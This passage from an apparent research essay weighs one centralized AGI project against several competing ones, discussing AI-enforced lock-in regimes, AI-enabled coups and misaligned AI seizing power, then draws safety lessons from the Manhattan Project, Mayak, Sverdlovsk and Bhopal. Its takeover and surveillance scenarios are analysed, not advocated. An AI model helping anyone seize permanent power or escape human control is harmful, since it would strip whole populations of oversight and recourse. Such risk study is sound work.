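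Finally, the regime has to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and his coauthors assume that by this point it has uncontested military and economic dominance, so it could in principle assign an AI to watch each person on Earth. They note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent processing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost $87,600 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so ten years later the same surveillance might cost between about $290 and $14,600 a year. They doubt that a regime would need nearly this much surveillance, because it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power, or escaping into space to found one.

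The AI systems keep enforcing the founders' aims after the founders die, and no successor comes to power who might want different ones.

Finnveden and his coauthors find the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, but they are less sure about keeping the AI's values fixed. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop changing. They don't estimate how likely anyone is to build such a regime.

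### Would it really last?

History seems to count against lock-in. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case for this century's importance and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote the much fuller "AGI and Lock-in".

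That paper replies that regimes have fallen for particular reasons, and that AI could remove several of them. It cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, so old age is not what ends most dictatorships. Many fall when soldiers or security forces turn on the ruler or stand aside while others do, and a ruler with loyal AI systems would no longer depend on such people. The historical record, though strong evidence about a regime that still needs human generals, is therefore weak evidence about a fully automated one.

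If AI replaces the generals, the founders no longer have to fear them, but they still have to fear one another. An AI loyal to five people needs a rule for what to do when they disagree, and any of the five might try to change that rule. They could build a compromise into the AI and have it enforce the terms, as Finnveden and his coauthors suggest for groups with conflicting values. But to agree on those terms, they would have to trust one another when they had the most to gain from betrayal.

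Foreign rivals are a bigger obstacle, because a coup in one country does not bring the uncontested dominance that the lock-in argument depends on. A foreign power can invade the regime, outgrow it, or undermine it by example. "AGI and Lock-in" cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people in other societies were richer and happier. The regime's methods for keeping its values fixed would make it more vulnerable, since a state that halts technological progress falls behind those that don't. An American dictatorship with a six-month lead over China might last for decades, but to become permanent it would have to turn that lead into world dominance or reach a lasting settlement with its rivals.

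Rival countries make permanent rule less likely, but they could also make war or a loss of control to AI more likely. Forethought warns that countries that expect the first AGI project to become a world government may steal its model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack it.

A few people could still seize power if several companies were developing AGI. One company might pull far ahead once its AI begins to do most of the research, and its leaders would then have exclusive access to the most capable AI without any merger. Forethought suggests that the chief executive could then outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them, or ignore them. Several companies could also all supply obedient AI to the same president. The danger of centralizing is therefore only the amount by which a single project would increase a risk that already exists.

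### A break-even calculation

Extinction and a permanent seizure of power may not be equally bad. Suppose, again with invented figures and mutually exclusive outcomes, that several competing projects carry a 10% risk of extinction (including loss of control to AI) and a 2% risk that a small group seizes power permanently. Suppose also that a single project, which has less reason to race, carries a 6% risk of extinction and an 8% risk of permanent seizure.

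Let w be how bad a permanent seizure of power is compared with extinction, from 0 (not a catastrophe) to 1 (equally bad). The weighted risk is 10 + 2w for several projects and 6 + 8w for one. The two risks are equal when w = 2/3.

| Weight on seizure, w | Several projects | One project | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (extinction alone) | 10.0 | 6.0 | One |
| 0.1 | 10.2 | 6.8 | One |
| 2/3 | 11.3 | 11.3 | Equal |
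| 1 | 12.0 | 14.0 | Several |

In general, the break-even weight is the reduction in extinction risk divided by the increase in seizure risk. On these figures, the single project is the better choice for someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is half as bad as extinction, but not for someone who thinks it is nearly as bad.

Some people do give human takeover a low weight. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* objected that if a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and prevents one, it "might be the best thing that could happen to humanity". But a takeover in one country would end the race between states only if that country were far ahead. According to another comment in the discussion, someone who attempts an AI-enabled coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters have to trust the AI and can't easily use people to control it.

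That possibility also contradicts the assumption that a seizure by people and a loss of control to AI are separate outcomes. If a quarter of the seizures in the example ended with AI in charge, several projects would have a 10.5% risk of loss of control to AI and a 1.5% risk of a seizure that left people in charge. For one project, those risks would be 8% and 6%. The break-even weight would fall from 0.67 to about 0.56.

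Doubts about lock-in, by contrast, favor the single project. Its seizure risk of 8% might be the product of a 20% chance of a coup and a 40% chance that the resulting regime becomes permanent. If foreign rivals or internal quarrels halved the chance of permanence in both arrangements, the seizure risk would be 4% with a single project and 1% with the alternative. The break-even weight would then be 4/3, so even someone who considers permanent dictatorship as bad as extinction would find the single project less risky, with a total of 10% against 11%.

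All of these results depend on the single project lowering the extinction risk. If it raised that risk from 10% to 11%, perhaps by provoking a faster race with a foreign rival, and the seizure risk still rose to 8%, it would be the worse choice under both definitions. If the extinction risk stayed at 10%, the race-centered definition would give no reason to merge, and any weight given to the harm of dictatorship would be a reason not to.

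## The Manhattan Project's record on safety, secrecy and stopping

In the race models, a developer without rivals has no reason to cut corners on safety. The Manhattan Project is a rare historical test of that prediction, because its only feared rival gave up years before the work was finished. The United States Army ran the project, which built the first atomic bombs, from 1942 until the end of 1946. It was fully centralized, since the government let nobody else in the country build a bomb.

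General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project. Factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated out the rare form of uranium that can explode, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts American spending over the last three years of the effort at $1.8 billion, more than 100 times the total for the previous three.

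### Accidents at work

The Manhattan Project did well by the ordinary measures of industrial safety. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that ran it, reported in its own history that injury rates averaged 62% below comparable rates in private industry over 848 million hours of work. The Nuclear Museum's *Safety* (2014) counts 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries between January 1943 and June 1945. The Army estimated that its safety program had saved 94 lives.

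Those figures leave out Los Alamos, which reported directly to Groves and had about a twentieth of the workforce. *How to die at Los Alamos* (Wellerstein, 2015) lists 24 deaths there up to September 1946. Twelve were in the Army's 30-month period, eight of them on the job. On that rough count, work at Los Alamos was more than twice as deadly as work elsewhere in the project. But the laboratory was so small that including it would raise the overall death rate by only about 7%.

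A better reason for caution about the Army's figures is that few outsiders could check conditions. The Army usually refused entry to state labor inspectors and to the insurers who covered workplace injuries. Secrecy also kept the Army from circulating solutions to unusual hazards among its sites, so safety staff had to carry them in person. To make up for the missing inspectors, the Army built its own safety staff, which reached 72 in June 1944, and required every main contractor with 1,000 or more workers to employ a full-time safety engineer. At Oak Ridge, five separate safeguards protected workers who had to enter tanks containing high-voltage equipment.

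The Manhattan District thought that its safety measures made the work faster. When one contractor gave safety lines to a crew cleaning overhead beams, the men worked fast enough that half as many could do the job. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes the opposite, that every precaution slows a team down. The Army's view is plausible for falls and electric shocks, because an injured worker stops work at once. Most of the deaths were from ordinary accidents like these. *Operational accidents and radiation exposure experience* attributes 184 of the 321 deaths in the American atomic program between 1943 and 1975 to construction.

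The project handled less familiar hazards worse. In September 1944 a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride exploded at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. The Navy had a pilot plant for enriching uranium there and was training men for a much larger plant that the Army was rushing to build at Oak Ridge. The blast broke nearby steam pipes, and the steam reacted with the uranium compound to form hydrofluoric acid. Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs died, and officials kept the cause secret.

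Two Los Alamos physicists were fatally irradiated while testing how close a plutonium core was to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night, stacking heavy metal bricks around the core, when he dropped one onto it. The burst of radiation killed him 25 days later. On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same core, using only a screwdriver blade to hold the gap open. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. According to Wellerstein, the laboratory halted such experiments only after Slotin's death, and kept them on hold until it had new safety rules.

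Neither man was in a race, since Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident and no other country was close to having a bomb. Wartime habits may explain the first death, but they explain the second, nine months later, less well. In the race model, a team with no competitors takes no risks, but people on the real project still took them, having done a dangerous thing many times without an accident.

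### Harm that took longer to appear

Radiation can cause cancer decades after exposure, too late to have delayed work on the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, Stafford Warren, the project's medical chief, believed that "normal industrial practices were good enough" and wanted special standards only where there was proof of prompt and clear-cut biological harm. This rule gave little protection against injuries that take years to appear. The project did take precautions, such as giving plutonium workers masks, swabbing their noses for dust, and building the first Hanford reactor with three independent ways to shut down.

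Some of the safety research did harm. To estimate how much plutonium a worker had absorbed, doctors needed to know how quickly the body excretes it. From April 1945 they injected plutonium into hospital patients, starting with Ebb Cade, a construction worker recovering from a car crash at Oak Ridge. By July 1947 doctors working for the project and its successor had injected 18 people, almost all without informed consent.

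On July 16, 1945, the project set off the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert. Soldiers stood by to evacuate people who lived nearby, but the Army moved nobody, even though fallout landed on ranches. It told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up. Five days later Warren advised Groves to hold any similar test at a site with nobody living within about 150 miles. Congress did not make New Mexicans who had lived downwind eligible for compensation until 2025.

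Haste caused harm most directly at Hanford. Used reactor fuel contains iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Leaving the fuel for an extra 40 days before dissolving it to extract the plutonium would have reduced the iodine to about a thirtieth. In 1945 the operators dissolved it early to get the plutonium sooner, and the chimneys released several hundred thousand curies of iodine-131, compared with about 20 in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The iodine from Hanford settled on pasture and got into milk. The public did not learn the size of the releases until 1986, when the government opened the records.

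The comparison with private industry leaves all of this out. The project was careful to avoid accidents that would delay it but much less careful about later harm, which often fell on people who did not work for it. An AI project judged by its own incident count could look equally good.

### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

One possible accident would have been a catastrophe under either definition. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe dismissed the idea at once, but Arthur Compton, who directed the plutonium research, was alarmed. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition* relays the novelist Pearl Buck's later report that Compton told Oppenheimer all work should stop if there was even the slightest chance of this happening.

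Physicists satisfied themselves during the war that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote out the argument in August 1946, a year after Trinity. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy that its electrons would radiate away. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Where they were unsure of the physics, they chose assumptions that overstated the danger, such as that nuclei fused as often as their size allowed. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. The margin was narrowest around 100 billion degrees, where losses were 1.6 times the gains.

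The factor of 1.6 applied to conditions that no bomb of the time could come near. To heat a large enough ball of air to the temperature required, a bomb would have to split more than a million kilograms of material, even if all its energy went into the air. The Trinity bomb split about one kilogram. Hot electrons would also lose energy to light, which widened the margin further. The three physicists nevertheless called for more work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979, a calculation at the Livermore weapons laboratory ruled out a runaway reaction in both the air and the oceans.

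The project took its one extinction risk seriously, and by Buck's account a senior scientist had in mind a condition for stopping. But the people who checked the calculations were also building the bomb, and secrecy kept anyone else from reviewing their work before the test. They could settle the question with pencil and paper because they understood the forces between nuclei very well. AI developers do not yet have a theory that lets them calculate how far a system is from escaping human control.

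### Who knew, and who didn't

Groves relied on compartmentalization, the rule that each person should know only what their job required. Most workers at Oak Ridge learned what they had been making when the news of Hiroshima broke. Oppenheimer won a partial exception for Los Alamos, where scientists discussed one another's problems at weekly meetings.

Secrecy created a safety hazard at Oak Ridge, where workers stored enriched uranium in solution without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. The physicist Richard Feynman, who went to inspect the plant, later recalled that the Army refused to tell them until Los Alamos declined to take responsibility for the plant's safety. In July 1945, according to a memo that Emily Strasser quotes in a comment on Wellerstein's article, officials were discussing how to rotate workers away from exposure without making the others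 suspicious.

Most members of Congress funded the project without knowing what it was. The War Department drew on general military funds until 1944. That year Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, briefed a few congressional leaders, who got the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, had asked about the enormous plant at Hanford but dropped the matter at Stimson's request. He received his first full briefing on April 25, 1945, 13 days after he became president.

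The Soviet Union had known of the bomb since 1941. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British program, moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and gave the Soviets detailed documents about the implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the laboratory, independently described the same design to them in October 1944. Compartmentalization did little to stop either man, because both had legitimate access to the most important compartment. Ord writes that Soviet recruiters rarely offered scientists money and found it more effective to appeal to the good of the world. He cites common estimates that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years in developing the bomb they tested in 1949.

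Secrecy therefore worked best against the people who were supposed to supervise the project, though Germany and Japan also seem to have learned little. Ord infers from the success of Soviet espionage that an AI project with security as good as that of Los Alamos would still lose its key ideas within about two months to two years, and so should not put off safety work until it has a lead. He grants that the Soviets had unusual advantages, including widespread sympathy for communism. However, even with stolen drawings, the Soviets needed years to find uranium and build reactors, whereas someone who steals model weights needs only computers to run them.

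### After Germany dropped out

The United States started its program because it feared a German bomb. Germany had mostly given up by 1942, largely for practical reasons, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The Americans didn't know that, so they kept racing Germany for two years.

In November 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not about to get one. Groves wanted firmer proof and got it the following April, when the mission captured the Germans' unfinished reactor.

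Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British, left in December 1944. He had joined to make sure that Hitler would not be the only one with a bomb, and that reason no longer applied. He is the only scientist known to have left the project on those grounds. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviets, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his departure could not prompt anyone to follow. Rotblat later wrote that many who stayed wanted to see whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan or feared for their careers.

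Oppenheimer testified years later that his laboratory had never worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered in May 1945. By then the project had other purposes. In September 1944, before the Strasbourg papers were found, Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed that the bomb might be used against Japan. Ord lists the reasons officials gave in 1945: to avoid an invasion that might kill more people than the bombs, to end the war before the Soviets could claim a share in it, and to impress them. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, added that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

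The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's defeat, which is strong evidence that a project can outlive its rival. People who hope that a leader far ahead will slow down assume that it was hurrying only because of its competitor, but by 1945 thousands of people had other reasons to finish the bomb. The Manhattan Project is weaker evidence about what a project would do in peacetime, because the war with Japan was still killing people every week, which was a reason to hurry that had nothing to do with Germany. Once that war ended, the project shrank as scientists returned to their universities and construction tailed off. But the government kept making bombs, and it set off two more at Bikini Atoll in July 1946.

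### Who decided on use, and how civilians took over

In 1941 Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small group of senior officials. His science adviser, Vannevar Bush, told the atomic scientists not to consider or suggest policy, which Ord regards as a serious mistake, since much of the best thinking on the subject came from them. In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, eight civilians including himself, Byrnes and Bush. It recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning, though one member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, later dissented. Four leading scientists, Oppenheimer among them, advised that they could think of no harmless demonstration likely to end the war. The physicist Leo Szilard and 69 others at the project petitioned Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender on known terms first, but the petition never reached him.

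Truman mostly approved a plan that others had made, and Groves later described the president's part as a decision not to interfere. Groves drafted the order of July 25, which directed the air force to drop the first bomb after about August 3 and further ones as soon as they were ready, so the attack on Nagasaki needed no new decision from the president. On August 10 Truman ordered that no third bomb be dropped without his express authority. Today the US president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and sees a parallel in the heads of AI companies, who individually decide whether to release models that might eventually harm millions.

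Congress took up the question of permanent control after the war. The War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run atomic energy, and many of the project's scientists lobbied against it. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946, gave the laboratories, the factories and the bombs themselves to a commission of five civilians, whom the president would nominate and the Senate confirm. A joint committee of Congress would watch over them. The commission took over on January 1, 1947. (An American plan for international control was meanwhile failing at the United Nations.)

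The new law left the monopoly in place, making the government the sole owner of the material for bombs and treating nearly all information about bombs as secret from the moment anyone produced it. The habits of secrecy survived too. In April 1947 an official at the new commission ordered that documents about experiments on people stay classified if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

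In 1947 the US Army handed over the world's only atomic bombs because a law required it to. But the Army depended on Congress for money and on scientists for expertise. The leaders of an AGI project might not depend on other people in that way, so the handover is weak evidence that they would obey a similar law.

Gibbons and Ord both warn against relying too heavily on the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project. Gibbons notes that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a powerful, general-purpose system to the public. Ord points out that AI is not a weapon, that companies build it, and that the world is not at total war. He also calls the bomb something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one and their technical failures can be compared. Their decisions about stopping can't be compared in the same way, because when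 Germany surrendered, only the United States was near enough to a bomb for stopping to be a real choice.

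## Soviet secret weapons programs and what to compare them with

The Manhattan Project lasted about four years, and an elected Congress eventually took it away from the Army. The Soviet Union ran secret weapons programs for decades with no such check. At the plutonium complex now called Mayak, managers dumped nuclear waste in a river that villagers drank from, and in 1957 a waste tank exploded. Another program leaked anthrax over a city in 1979. Secrecy and state control alone don't explain these disasters. The US Navy has run reactors in secret for 70 years with a far better record, and the chemical leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands, came from a private company's pesticide plant.

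### Mayak: plutonium before everything else

Lavrentiy Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, led the Soviet bomb project. Construction of Mayak, in the southern Urals, began in May 1946. The first reactor started up in June 1948, and by August 1949 the complex had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, which exploded that month. The schedule allowed little time for repairs. In January 1949 corrosion forced the operators to empty the reactor. They had no second load of uranium, so they pulled out the fuel and sorted it for reuse, and many received large doses of radiation.

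People typically absorb two or three millisieverts of radiation a year from natural sources. The average Mayak worker received about 200 or more millisieverts a year until 1953, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*. (Researchers often give such doses in milligrays, which are numerically equal to millisieverts for this kind of radiation.) Workers also inhaled plutonium dust, especially between 1949 and 1958, when they had no respirators.

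Inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials can't fully explain these exposures, though it is the explanation given in *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*. The Soviet authorities had adopted radiation rules in 1948, and the complex measured its workers' doses from the start. Average doses were far higher than at Hanford, the American plutonium site, where people were also learning as they worked. Mayak's safety staff belonged to the program whose targets they would have disrupted by enforcing the rules, and nobody outside the program could order a shutdown.

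Extracting plutonium produces liquid waste, which Mayak discharged into the small Techa River. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) puts the total radioactivity discharged from 1949 to 1956 at more than 100 petabecquerels, or about 2.7 million curies. About 98% of it went into the river between December 1949 and November 1951. Downstream, 23,500 people lived in 41 villages, and many of them used the river for drinking and cooking. The waste contained strontium-90, which the body absorbs like calcium and stores in bone.

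In August 1951 the authorities banned the use of river water at Metlino, 7 kilometers downstream. The other villages got wells only in 1953 and 1954 (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023, *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*). By then it was too late to prevent most of the harm, because villagers took in about 95% of their strontium between 1950 and 1953. Officials moved about 7,500 people away between 1953 and 1961, after they had received average doses of 35 to 1,700 millisieverts, depending on the village. Officials also fenced off riverbanks and banned fishing without explaining the danger. Later studies attributed more than half of the villagers' leukemia deaths, and a few percent of their deaths from other cancers, to the radiation.

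On September 29, 1957, a tank of concentrated waste exploded at Mayak. Its cooling system had failed long before and nobody had repaired it, so the waste had heated up and dried out. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because Mayak's own town was secret. The explosion released about 20 million curies, nine-tenths of which fell close to the site. Wind carried the rest northeast over a strip about 300 kilometers long, and 270,000 people lived in the contaminated districts.

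People in the worst-hit villages were gone within ten days, but some of those living 35 to 55 kilometers away waited up to 250 days to leave, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*. That paper estimates that people in the worst-hit villages received external doses of 650 to 1,300 millisieverts. Standring and colleagues give a lower average of 570 millisieverts to the bone marrow for the 1,054 residents of the three nearest villages. There is no reliable count of the deaths, though some lists give 200 or more on weak evidence.

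A regional newspaper said the glow in the sky was the northern lights. Moscow did not acknowledge the explosion until 1989. When Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described it in a British magazine in 1976, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story rubbish. The CIA had known for years that an accident had happened and had also kept quiet. For two decades, most engineers who stored similar waste in other countries had no chance to learn from the explosion.

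Mayak's managers responded to the contamination of the Techa by diverting much of the waste, from 1951, to Lake Karachay, a small lake with no outlet. In the spring of 1967 part of the lake dried up, and wind spread the contaminated mud over an area with about 41,500 inhabitants. Mayak was still discharging waste into the lake in 2005, when Russian officials planned to end the discharges by 2009.

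Soviet doctors had been collecting data on the exposed population since the early 1950s. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) describes three decades of joint research after foreign scientists gained access to the data. The research covered about 30,000 workers and more than 60,000 residents, and it has informed international standards for radiation protection. American funding ended after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

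### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Soviet biological weapons program began in 1928, and its leaders learned from an accident nine years later. Abram Berlin, the deputy director of the army's institute, unknowingly infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine, then traveled to Moscow to report on his progress. He infected two other people, and all three died. The Kremlin then moved the institute to an island in a lake about 350 kilometers away (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The leaders had a personal reason to act, since the infection had reached their own city, but they later let the army make anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million.

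The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but continued its program illegally. The United States had already renounced such weapons. Britain's draft of the treaty had included on-site inspections, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed them. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates a massive expansion of the Soviet program to the end of 1971, just before the signing. The program grew to 40 or 50 facilities, some run by Biopreparat, an organization with a civilian cover story. Several factories were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

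On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped through an exhaust vent at Compound 19, an army facility in Sverdlovsk, after workers removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* relays an account in which the machines ran as usual for several hours. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the release to miscommunication about a filter that was out for cleaning. Either way, it was an ordinary factory mistake that an outside inspector might have guarded against by insisting on an alarm or an automatic shutoff. But the army controlled access to the facility, and the treaty gave foreigners no right to inspect it.

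The victims most often fell ill nine or ten days after breathing in the spores, which left time to give them antibiotics. The city's doctors confirmed anthrax on April 11 and worked on the theory that people had eaten contaminated meat. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, and officials burned uninspected meat at roadblocks. But many victims had inhaled the spores at work, where their colleagues were at risk too. The date of first symptoms is known from case records for 50 of the people who died, and 27 of them fell ill after April 11. A prompt warning from the compound might have saved some of them, if anyone there had realized in time what had happened. From mid-April the city vaccinated most eligible adults in the district, which may have prevented some deaths.

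The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records. In 1988 Soviet physicians visited the United States with a detailed account of 96 cases and 64 deaths, all of which they attributed to infected animals and meat. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had arranged the visit, thought their explanation "completely plausible" (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). American intelligence analysts did not believe the explanation.

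After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson went to Sverdlovsk with a team and found that the analysts had been right about the source. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) rebuilt the missing records from gravestones, family interviews, pathologists' notes, and a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate their families. They dropped three people whose tissue did not support the diagnosis and added an unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors.

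The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these 77 people, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty of these places were in a strip about 4 kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended military reserve classes inside it, starting on Monday, April 2. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the line for most of that day and rarely did so again that month. The first people fell ill on April 4.

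Meselson and colleagues could not tell why the spores had escaped or what the compound was doing with them. They estimated that it had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores. American weapons experts thought the amount must have been pounds, and the size of the leak remains in dispute.

The military's secrecy may also have misled the politicians above it. Boris Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief in the region in 1979, later said he had believed the Sverdlovsk works were closed for good, then learned that the military had moved them elsewhere. His account flatters him, but Kremlin papers from 1990 fit the same pattern. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, describes how the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the outbreak was under investigation, but backed down when the defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, insisted that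 there had been no accident. In May a senior colleague sent Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, a misleading account of the program. Leitenberg writes that military officials habitually lied to the country's leadership. But he also says that Gorbachev knew an illegal program existed and denied it to foreign leaders.

After the leak, the Soviet Union built a new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The site was more isolated, but still no one outside the program checked its filters. Leitenberg noted in 2014 that three of the military's laboratories remained closed to foreign inspectors.

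### American bombs and their accidents

The United States also exposed people to fallout and then misled the public about it. On March 1, 1954, it tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that most of the lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout landed on inhabited atolls to the east. The Navy evacuated 28 American servicemen from one of them the next day, but did not evacuate the people of Rongelap until the day after that. By then the islanders had received well over 1,000 millisieverts. Officials announced that the evacuees were well, and in 1957 let the islanders return to Rongelap, which was still contaminated.

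But news of Castle Bravo became public within about two weeks. The fallout had also hit a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which returned home with 23 sick men, one of whom died that September. American officials could not stop Japanese newspapers from reporting the crew's story. The protests that followed helped lead to the 1963 treaty under which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere.

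The American military also handled finished weapons less safely than the public knew. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. A government engineer later concluded, in a memo that did not become public until 2013, that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In 1966 a midair collision scattered plutonium around the Spanish village of Palomares. None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion, thanks to careful design and luck.

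One improvement came from outsiders with security clearance. In 1960, members of the congressional committee on atomic energy toured bases in Europe and were alarmed at how few people guarded the American bombs there. Their complaints led President Kennedy to order coded locks for the weapons in 1962. The program stayed secret, but the committee controlled legislation and its members did not depend on the military for promotion.

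### Rickover's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program from the late 1940s until 1982. It was a secret state program with a Soviet competitor, and it moved quickly, putting the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, to sea in 1955. By the Navy's own count, its reactors have since run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without an accident that harmed people or the environment. Most of the evidence comes from the Navy, which is a reason for some caution. However, the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe failed, and an automatic reactor shutdown may have left it without the power it needed to surface.

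Rickover both built the reactors and regulated their safety, so the regulator was inside the program, as at Mayak. But his inspectors did not answer to the captains and shipyard managers whose schedules they disrupted. His representatives at the shipyards reported directly to him, and examiners could stop a ship from running its reactor if the crew failed their tests. Crews had to report small faults, which his staff studied so that other ships could avoid them. Civilian safety advisers at the Atomic Energy Commission also reviewed the designs. Rickover stayed in charge for three decades, so he had to deal with the results of his own decisions, unlike an officer who moves on after two years.

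Two military reactor programs similar to Admiral Rickover's in the US Navy had fatal accidents in 1961. In January, a small US Army reactor in Idaho called SL-1 killed its three operators. One of them had pulled a control rod out too far by hand, and the Army had accepted a design in which a single rod could set off a runaway reaction. In July, the reactor on the Soviet submarine K-19 lost its cooling at sea. The builders had not installed a backup cooling system, and eight of the men who improvised one died within three weeks. All three programs were at least partly secret and used fairly new technology. Rickover's had the strictest inspection and the best safety record. That is encouraging, though his unusual ability and stubbornness may explain part of it.

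### Bhopal

On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous liquid, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, was losing money, and its managers had cut staff and maintenance. They had switched off the refrigeration meant to keep the chemical cool, and the flare for burning off escaping gas was out of service. A cloud of gas drifted over crowded neighborhoods nearby. Indian authorities have recognized more than 5,000 deaths, and some estimates are several times higher. Union Carbide blames sabotage, but that would not explain why so much of the safety equipment was off.

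Bhopal killed far more people than the Sverdlovsk leak, though it involved no dictatorship, arms race or secret weapon. Company auditors had listed serious hazards at the plant in 1982, and a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had published several warnings. The state's few factory inspectors had little expertise in such chemicals and left the plant running. Residents did not know what the plant stored or what to do if it leaked.

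Publicity did make the disaster easier to learn from. In 1986 the US Congress required companies to tell nearby communities about the dangerous chemicals they kept. After 1957, Soviet villagers living beside nuclear waste got no comparable right, because their government did not acknowledge that anything had happened.

### A biased sample

| Program | Owner | Who could stop unsafe work | When the public learned of the harm |
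|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak | State | Only the program and its political masters | After decades |
| Compound 19 | State | Only the program and its political masters | Rumors within months; official admission after 13 years |
| Castle Bravo | State | The task force and its superiors | After about two weeks |
| US Naval Reactors | State | Inspectors separate from ships and shipyards | Small faults circulated inside the program |
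| Bhopal | Mostly private | Managers and state inspectors, who did not act | At once |

These cases can't establish how dangerous secret programs are in general. Mayak, Sverdlovsk and Bhopal are famous because of their disasters, and few people write histories of secret laboratories that had no accidents. A list of disasters also leaves out how many programs could have had one. Three disasters among five secret programs would suggest a much higher risk than three among 500.

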